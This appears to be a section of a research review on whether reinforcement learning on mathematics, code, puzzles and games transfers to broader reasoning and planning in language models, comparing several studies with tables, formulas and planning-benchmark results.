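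Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Qwen models are pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task may draw out skills they already have. Their pretraining data included fewer logic puzzles, so they have to learn the skills for those from scratch. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the researchers work, presents this as the reason for the pattern. But Cheng and colleagues call it a hypothesis, and they didn't measure how often each kind of problem appeared in the pretraining data.

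Difficulty could also explain the pattern. ARC-AGI and the main simulation test were among the tasks with the lowest starting scores, and training on other domains also did little to raise scores on hard mathematics and code tests.

Answer format is a third possibility. Zebra puzzles give partial credit, so even a random arrangement of people and houses should earn some points. The mathematics models scored 1% or less, which suggests that most of their answers were incomplete or unreadable to the scorer. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out such problems in the transfer experiment by training until scores levelled off and by using the same general instructions throughout. But some tasks in Guru require a boxed answer, while others require an answer between special tags or in a structured data format. A model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for learning the other formats.

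The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Training on mostly harder mathematics problems instead of the full range raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the HumanEval score from 82.3 to 73.1. Scores on harder tests outside mathematics changed less, falling 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench and rising 3.5 points on a test about tables. A developer who selects only the hardest problems to improve a model's competition mathematics may therefore make it worse at simple programming.

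### Mixing subjects and merging specialists

Commercial developers usually want a model that is good at several subjects. They can train it on all of them at once, or train a specialist in each and combine the specialists. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 14 million examples so that it could write long solutions and follow instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train specialists in mathematics, code, science, following instructions, and using software tools in a simulated workplace. Each specialist received 400 updates, and a model trained on a mixture of all five subjects received 1,000.

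| Test | Before | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Tool use | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| GPQA | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

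The mathematics specialist improved more on GPQA's science questions than the science specialist did. The researchers suggest that GPQA scores depend more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. Format effects are less of a worry here than with a base model, because the models had already been extensively fine-tuned.

None of the other four kinds of training changed the score on BFCL, a test of tool use, by more than about half a point. This matters for strategic competence because carrying out a plan usually means acting, seeing what happened and acting again, and only the tool-use training gave the model practice at this. Tool-use training transferred more to coding, raising the LiveCodeBench score by 7 points.

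When training included tool use, adding other subjects seemed to help. The mixed model scored 1.6 points higher on BFCL than the tool-use specialist. Combining the weights of the tool-use and code specialists, without further training, gave a score of 62.3, compared with 59.1 for the tool-use specialist alone.

Mixing and merging produced similar results. The mixed model averaged 61.2 across nine benchmarks, while a single model that learned from all five specialists averaged 61.6. The mixed model needed 58% as much computing time. With equal numbers of updates, mixing scored 4 points higher.

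But the mixed model was worse at judging its own reasoning. In this test, a model sees its reasoning without the final answer and must say whether the reasoning is good enough to support a correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model's judgments were right 83.3% of the time on average. The mixed model scored 58.1%, while the tool-use specialist scored 91.1%. On instruction-following questions, the mixed model scored only 27.5%. It answered about 93% of those questions correctly, so it could have scored about 93% by approving everything. Part of the drop may be a format effect, since the scoring treated a missing verdict as disapproval.

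Other work has found more interference between domains. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems at a time from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on other domains interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles. This seems to conflict with Guru, in which mathematics and science were among the domains that gained most from training on other domains. Both results would make sense if almost any training affects a model's ability at mathematics, for better or worse, while its ability at logic puzzles changes little without direct practice.

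All of these experiments used tasks with answers that are fairly easy to check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared such tasks with open-ended requests, where a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, provided the reward. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an automatic checker. But models got substantially better at open-ended tasks only when a reward model scored their answers during training, and the gains were larger when the training requests were more open-ended. If strategy questions are like other open-ended tasks in this respect, training on checkable problems alone may not make models much better at them.

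### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on LiveCodeBench, the only test outside mathematics that they both used. Scores rose from 29.7 to 40.6 in Huan and colleagues' experiment and from 17.5 to 20.3 in Hu and colleagues'. The studies disagree about everything else, and at least three differences between them contribute to the disagreement.

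The starting models had different amounts of room to improve. Huan and colleagues began with a 14-billion-parameter base model that often failed to answer in the expected form, so training could raise its scores on many kinds of test at once. Hu and colleagues used a model about a tenth of that size that had already learned to reason at length.

The smaller model also gained only 3 points in mathematics, compared with about 26 for Huan and colleagues' larger model. The larger model's average gain in science, programming and healthcare exams was a little over a third of its gain in mathematics. If the same share had transferred in the smaller model, its other scores would have risen by about 1 point, which is too little to detect reliably in a single run.

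The choice of benchmarks also matters. Apart from programming, Hu and colleagues tested medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Huan and colleagues tested science and planning, where mathematical habits are more likely to help. Scores on HeadQA, their closest equivalent to a medical test, rose by only 2.6 points. In Hu and colleagues' study, MedQA scores fell by 2.8 points, but the model started close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it probably knew too little medicine for better reasoning to help.

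The disagreement looks larger than it is because the teams averaged their results differently. Hu and colleagues weighted each test by its number of answers and found that the copy trained on mathematics lost 1.81 points on the 12 out-of-domain tests. If each test counts equally, the same scores give a gain of about 0.5 points.

The copy looks even better on Huan and colleagues' Transferability Index, but most of its score comes from one test. Its relative gains average 6.0% in mathematics and 5.0% on the out-of-domain tests (leaving out one on which the starting model scored zero), which gives an index of about 82. That is close to the 79.6 they published for transfer from mathematics to other reasoning. Without Codeforces problems, on which the copy's score rose from 2.4% to 3.4%, the index is about 22.

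The measures can't explain the whole difference, since Huan and colleagues' model also gained 15 percentage points on GPQA. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that its mathematics specialist improved by about as much on the same test after extensive fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning on mathematics probably helps with programming and science questions that involve calculation. Neither study gives good evidence that it helps with law or medicine. A fairer test would use a larger model that already answers in the right form and knows those subjects well, and repeat the training several times.

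## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or draws out existing ones

How much reinforcement learning can improve a model depends on whether it teaches new skills or only draws out those the model gained in pretraining. If it only draws out skills, pretraining limits the result, and a developer could estimate that limit by giving the base model many attempts at a hard task. If it also teaches skills, the model could keep improving as training continues, and a developer could learn little from testing the base model about how well the finished one will plan.

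### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n attempts, count the number that are correct (c), and calculate:

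pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 17 × 24 right in two of eight attempts. There are 28 ways to pick two attempts, and in 15 of them both answers are wrong, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 0.46. The same formula gives 0.25 for pass@1, 0.79 for pass@4 and 1 for pass@8. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over its problems.

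A trained model can do better than its base model on pass@1 and worse on pass@k for large k. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves 80 of them every time and the other 20 never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 80% and the base model solves about 5%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model solves about 99% and the trained model still solves 80%.

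Yue and colleagues found that, in mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

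"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given.

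The published scores support a weaker conclusion. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems using GRPO and tested it on 821 similar problems and on MATH500:

| Updates | Similar problems, 1 attempt | Similar problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
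| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 updates, the trained model trailed the base model by only 0.8 points (about seven problems) on the similar problems and was slightly ahead on MATH500. Of the five other reinforcement learning algorithms tested, three matched or beat the base model on the similar problems at 256 attempts, and all five beat it on MATH500. The loss is clear only after 450 updates. If each update used 128 problems, as listed in the settings, the model had by then gone through the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times. So much repetition may have made its answers unusually uniform.

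Luck is another difficulty, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model given a thousand attempts can sometimes guess the right one. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning in the base model's solutions to five of the six problems they could judge, and in the trained model's solutions to four of six.

But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it gets the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a model that reaches the answer this way can't yet solve such problems reliably. The programming results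 are more convincing, because a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

### Similar gains from different rewards

If training mostly draws out existing skills, what it rewards may not matter much. *Where and What to Reward?* tested this by training two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base. One was trained on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with an automatic checker scoring its answers. The other was trained on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with scores from a reward model that was given no correct answers.

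| Test | Before | Mathematics with checker | Chat with reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

The model can't have learned much competition mathematics from chat requests, so most of the mathematics it used must have come from pretraining. Most of the improvement in mathematics and code also appeared with only 1,000 training prompts. This fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that training on almost any subject draws out skills that Qwen models acquired in pretraining.

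Format effects explain little of the gain on MATH500. Only 1.8% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after either kind of training. But the reward model may have scored good reasoning higher even without access to the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't need an explicit check for correctness, but not that any reward would work.

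Rulin Shao and colleagues examine that more extreme possibility in their 2025 paper, *Spurious Rewards*. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) lists it among studies that trace gains from reinforcement learning to the base model or to misleading observations. A meaningless reward can only strengthen habits that a model already has. Pretraining gives different families of models different habits, so even if such a reward improves one family, it may not improve others.

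For open-ended requests, the reward mattered more. Training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, although some of that gain may have come from the base model learning to finish its answers properly. Replacing the checker with the reward model on the same problems raised the score only to 34.3, compared with 61.2 when the reward model was used on chat requests.

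### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that models can learn new skills from reinforcement learning by combining old ones. In their experiments, a model has to work out what a function does to a string of characters. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles its first letter, applying them in that order turns "abc" into "cba" and then "ccba". The researchers invented the task so that models couldn't have memorised the answers in pretraining.

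They first taught a model the individual functions by next-token prediction, then switched to reinforcement learning. The datasets they released on Hugging Face include 118,000 examples for the first stage and, for the second, 500,000 problems at each of levels 1 and 2. The level is apparently the number of functions to apply.

Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model very good at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training included combinations of two functions, the model learned to handle new pairs and longer combinations than any it had trained on. This ability carried over to a different task if the model already had the basic skills for it. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

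Yuan and colleagues think that pass@k comparisons miss such learning because researchers usually make them on tasks the base model can already solve with enough attempts. On MATH500, for example, a base model solved 96% of the problems within 256 attempts, so training could raise that score by at most four percentage points.

This result could still be called a kind of elicitation, since the model must have combined two functions correctly at least occasionally before training could help. Greater reliability can also look like a new skill. A model that applies each function correctly 70% of the time will get eight in a row right only 6% of the time, but at 95% per function it will succeed 66% of the time. Reliability at single functions can't be the whole explanation, though, because training on single functions alone didn't help with combinations.

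*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. Its problems chain together several calculations in an unusual number system, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a lot if the model's earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, the training didn't help at all, even though the model could do each part separately. This result may differ from Yuan and colleagues' because of the length of the chains, since their model could practise on pairs, while a model that never completes a chain of three to five parts has no successes to learn from.

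Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but they usually failed problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. The researchers then tested models on chains of three problems, averaging over eight attempts:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
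| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These models could already solve many of the three-part chains after training on single problems, so the table shows an existing skill getting stronger, not a new one appearing. It also shows that practice on short chains can help with longer ones even when the task isn't artificial.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models playing the number game Countdown. Reinforcement learning helped them solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and use new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. They remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to write the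 first number before it has worked out the rest.

Planning also involves combining steps that depend on one another, so these results matter for strategic competence. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks. It recommends training commercial agents on whole sequences of actions, in which the result of one step determines the next. A developer who did this to build a better office assistant would also give the model practice at something closer to planning than isolated mathematics problems are.

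### A method that disappears on harder problems

A model may learn a good method and still not use it when a problem looks different. Pang and Wang tested this by reversing the string task. They gave the model a program and its output, and it had to find several strings of digits that would produce that output.

In one example, the program replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. If the output is 22, the input must be two digits that differ by 2, such as 20, 31 or 42. A model can find such an input by writing and solving an equation, which Pang and Wang call derivation. It can also guess whole strings and run each one through the program, which they call enumeration.

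They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO on 18 functions and tested it on six others. In training, the outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two solutions. At the same level of difficulty, it scored about 91% on the new functions and used derivation in 85% of its answers. (Another language model classified the answers, and agreed with the researchers on 96 of the 100 they checked by hand.)

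Four further tests used harder problems. One required three to six solutions, another used outputs of six to ten digits, and a third did both. The fourth used functions that change the length of the string, which none of the training functions did. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to find more solutions. On the other three tests, the share of answers that used derivation fell below 50%, and on the length-changing functions accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of space.

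Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have a single solution. In one of these, a function reverses a string and adds 1 to every digit, and the model has to find the input that produces 352. It can subtract 1 from each digit to get 241, then reverse that to get 142, which is the only answer. The new problems were less like the tests than the original ones were, because every test asked for several solutions.

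The change made no noticeable difference to accuracy at the original level of difficulty. On the length-changing functions, the share of answers that used derivation rose from 48% to 92%, and accuracy rose from 6% to 25%. Two more pairs of training runs gave similar results. Adding more functions with many solutions didn't have this effect, so greater variety doesn't explain it.

The elicitation account fits part of this result. The model could already derive answers, and the one-solution problems made it do so in more situations. But choosing the right method was not enough, since the model derived 92% of its answers and still scored only 25%. Training on three one-solution problems for every ordinary one made the model derive answers even more often but lowered its accuracy. It made more mistakes in its derivations and sometimes gave fewer solutions than the question asked for.

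### Information gained at each step

Pang and Wang explain the benefit of one-solution problems by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. If N strings are possible and S of them are correct, the model needs this much information to find a correct one:

information needed = log₂(N ÷ S) bits

There are 10,000 strings of four digits, so finding the one correct string takes about 13.3 bits of information. An equation that fixes one digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining strings and supplies about 3.3 bits, so four such steps are enough. A wrong guess rules out only one string and supplies about 0.0001 bits. Derivation also scales much better than guessing, since a ten-digit string would take ten steps to derive, while guessing would mean searching 10 billion strings.

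Guessing is also less useful when there is only one solution. If 16 of the 10,000 strings work, a random guess succeeds once in 625 tries on average, but if only one works, once in 10,000. Training on one-solution problems therefore more clearly rewards derivation over guessing.

Training can favour useful steps even when the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of solving a problem. Copying out the question leaves that chance unchanged, writing a useful equation raises it to 80%, and solving the equation correctly raises it to 100%. These changes of 0, 70 and 20 percentage points add up to 90, the difference between the final reward of 1 (100%) and the initial chance of 0.1 (10%).

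GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so within a single answer the copied question gets as much credit as the equation. Over many attempts, though, answers with the equation succeed more often than answers without it, while the copied question appears in both kinds of answer. Pang and Wang prove that with large groups of attempts, the average update approaches what it would be if each token received credit for its own effect on the chance of success, apart from a scaling factor for each problem.

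They also tested two predictions of this account. Reducing the space for an answer from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 should favour derivation because the model has less room to guess. Adding conditions, such as forbidding certain digits in the first position, should also favour derivation because fewer strings are correct. Both changes increased the use of derivation on the harder tests, but overall accuracy was lower than with the equal mixture.

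The account explains which steps training rewards, but not why a model that derived 85% of its answers at one level of difficulty would stop doing so at another. The model trained without one-solution problems may have been settling on a method before analysing the problem, which would make the method more likely to fail on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang could predict that model's method better than chance from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. In the other model, they could do so only after it had gone through the function.

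The training helped only a little with ordinary mathematics. Across six benchmarks, the average score was 35.1 for the original model, 35.9 after training on the ordinary string problems, and 39.8 after training on the mixture. Most of the larger gain comes from the 2023 AMC and two years of the AIME. The mixture-trained model solved nine more of their 100 problems than the original did, and a different random choice of problems could easily have produced a smaller gain.

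### What the starting model needs

Reinforcement learning also depends on how well a model can do the task to begin with. Pang and Wang tried their ordinary string problems on two other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 27.1% at the original level of difficulty, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 updates. They left both out of the main experiment because Llama was too weak to show whether a learned method would carry over and Qwen had almost nothing left to learn. Their main result therefore comes from a single model, chosen because the task was at the edge of its ability.

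In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the starting model, using Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, which ones affect which others, and all the probabilities involved. The model must then calculate one more probability almost exactly.

The questions were of three kinds, illustrated here with a smoke alarm. An association question asks how likely a fire is, given that the alarm is sounding. An intervention question asks how likely a fire is if somebody sets off the alarm by hand, in which case the sound is no evidence of a fire. A counterfactual question asks whether an alarm that did sound would have sounded without the fire. Lu and colleagues trained each model on one kind of question and tested it on all three.

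One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in which the model gave the answer without any reasoning. When the training and test questions were of the same kind, reinforcement learning did better on association and intervention questions with the two larger models, but it did worse with the 3-billion-parameter model and on counterfactual questions at every size. In the two larger models, it also carried over better to other kinds of question.

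The models' written reasoning suggests why. To find a probability, a model usually has to sum over the possible values of variables that the question doesn't mention. After reinforcement learning, the larger models more often did this one or two variables at a time, instead of writing one long sum with many chances for error. They also made fewer mistakes about probability and causation, such as treating an intervention as an observation. The smallest model tried such calculations before training but seldom got them right, and training taught it to skip them and state an answer.

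None of the models Lu and colleagues examined answered counterfactual questions with the standard method, which sets up a second copy of the network for the imagined situation. Describing the method in the instructions barely changed accuracy. Reinforcement learning apparently had no successful uses of the method to build on.

Much of the larger models' advantage came from reasoning ability they had before this training. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning did better when it reasoned than the fine-tuned version did when it answered directly. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of letting a model reason.

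Reinforcement learning needs some initial success to reward, but this doesn't have to limit a model permanently. A model that learns to combine two steps may begin to succeed occasionally with three, and further training can then reward those successes. Developers can also supply the first successes through supervised fine-tuning, as *Select and Improve* did with two-part examples. A base model's score after many attempts is therefore a better guide to what one round of reinforcement learning can achieve than to what a long series of rounds on increasingly hard tasks could.

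## Planning puzzles and strategic games

The best language models now solve about as many hard planning puzzles as programs built specially for planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested both on 360 puzzles of eight kinds. In the paper's updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245. The best of three classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions, solved 234.

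### A plan for three blocks

One of the eight kinds is Blocksworld. Suppose that block C sits on block A, while block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. This plan works:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

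The order matters. A solver that clears A and immediately puts it on B has to undo that move to get B onto C.

Models have probably read many Blocksworld solutions, so researchers also test them on disguised versions. In "Mystery Blocksworld", picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking it becomes "overcome" and lifting it off another block becomes "feast". Under the rules printed in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an object can be attacked only if "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" are true, which stand for a clear top, a place on the table and an empty hand. The plan above would begin "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". This version is no harder for a program that works only from the rules.

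However, the odd words can cause other problems. In one test, a safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's response, rating it a medium risk for dangerous content. Other versions use random strings instead.

### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues wrote new puzzles so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and made them much harder than the usual ones. Some of the Blocksworld puzzles had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the rules in a formal language, two solved examples from other kinds of puzzle and a list of common mistakes. The models couldn't run programs or use other tools. A separate program checked every plan and rejected any with an illegal move.

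The table shows how many puzzles each system solved. Disguising the words does not affect the planners, so their scores are the same in both versions.

| System | All puzzles (360) | All, disguised | Blocksworld (45) | Blocksworld, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
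| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two kinds of puzzle with repetitive solutions. Gemini solved 36 more of those and 25 fewer of the other six kinds combined. Taking the best of the three planners for each kind of puzzle gives a total of 253 solved, so a user who ran all three would still solve more than Gemini did. The planners also need far fewer computing resources. Each ran on a single processor core, usually for seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

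Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and two others, but never the remaining four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in each group. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have hurt much more in the group it didn't recognise, so memory of the familiar puzzles probably explains little of the result.

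A model can score high without being good at searching for plans. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and in Blocksworld the simple method of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up always works. Gemini often did this. The hard part is carrying out hundreds of steps without losing track of a block, much as in the boxes test that Kim and colleagues used. Classical planners still have a large advantage at finding the shortest plan.

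### From PlanBench to o1

Language models were very poor at these puzzles until recently. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests whose Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks. They found that even GPT-4 failed most of the tests, and described the models as "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of 600 PlanBench puzzles, which needed between 2 and 16 steps. It solved 52.8% of them in the Mystery version, where earlier models had solved a few percent, and 37.3% with random strings, where earlier models had solved none. Its accuracy fell quickly on 110 harder puzzles, even when they weren't disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*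 found that the length of o1-preview's reasoning didn't track the amount of search a puzzle required, which suggests it wasn't searching as a planner does.

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with a classical planner on five kinds of puzzle and concluded that even the best language models weren't robust. Results for GPT-5 and the newer Gemini models have since made that conclusion outdated, at least for puzzles that are stated in full and where any valid plan counts as correct.

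### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

The improvement came as developers took up reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks that a program can check. Corrêa and colleagues write that GPT-5's improvement can "likely be attributed" to its training on problems that require reasoning. One comparison in their table supports this and indicates that a model's type matters more than its release date. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained to reason at length, solved 20 puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released a few months earlier, solved 157.

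But developers could also have trained the models on planning puzzles, since a program can check a plan as easily as a sum. The higher scores would then be in-domain gains. OpenAI and Google don't publish enough about their data to rule this out. The models also differ in size, pretraining and how much they are allowed to write. A model that writes out the position of every block after each move has an advantage over one that answers at once, whichever subject it learned to do this from.

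Settling the question would take a controlled experiment like Hu and colleagues', but with tests of planning. The closest existing result comes from Huan and colleagues' experiment, where ACPBench scores jumped, but that was probably mostly a format effect.

Results on logic puzzles are another reason to be cautious about claims that mathematics training improves reasoning in general. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models of several sizes on mathematics. The models improved on other mathematics tests but hardly changed at programming or science, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at zebra puzzles. These puzzles involve no actions, but like planning they require satisfying many conditions at once, so scores should have risen if mathematics training had improved that skill in general.

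### Learning to reason from games

Researchers have tested transfer from strategy to mathematics more directly than the reverse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three games with no mathematics problems at all:

- Tic-tac-toe.
- Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king.
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources such as wood and gold that they value differently.

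All three games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. It receives a reward only when the game ends: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Some positions are easier to win from, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the results for each role in each game:

advantage = result − running average for that game and role

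If the first player has recently averaged 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

Training lasted 400 updates of 128 samples each. The table gives average scores on eight tests: six in mathematics, GPQA, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each model on 25,000 games played by a larger model.

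| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that had already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. One would expect this difference if games mainly elicit reasoning that a base model already has, since other training would have drawn out most of it. Ren and colleagues' results with Countdown also fit this explanation.

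Format effects probably explain only part of the gain. Liu and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model worked examples before measuring its starting scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and self-play still raised those scores by 9.5 and 11.3 points, respectively.

Training worked only when winning depended on playing well. It collapsed against opponents that moved at random, even though the model could still collect rewards. Playing against a fixed Gemini model helped at first, and the trained model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that one opponent's weaknesses.

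They also claim that the games teach different skills that combine, but the evidence is thin, because training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's average to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did.

GPT-4.1 was used to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to find out what had carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions worked through a problem case by case, such as by comparing folding with calling in poker or trying n = 0, n = 1 and so on in mathematics. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions. The similar percentages for case-by-case reasoning don't show that the habit came from the games, because mathematical text is full of proofs by cases and Qwen models' pretraining data included a lot of it.

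### Rewarding reasoning that isn't tied to the game

A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no use in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that could apply elsewhere, such as listing the possible outcomes and comparing their expected values. They kept SPIRAL's three games and added two scores, both assigned by GPT-4:

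adjusted advantage = game advantage × transferability + 0.2 × progression

Transferability runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the reasoning uses abstract concepts, has a clear structure and appeals to general principles. Progression runs from −1 to 1 and depends on whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. Suppose a win has a game advantage of 0.6, and GPT-4 scores the reasoning 0.5 for transferability and 1 for progression. The adjusted advantage is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5.

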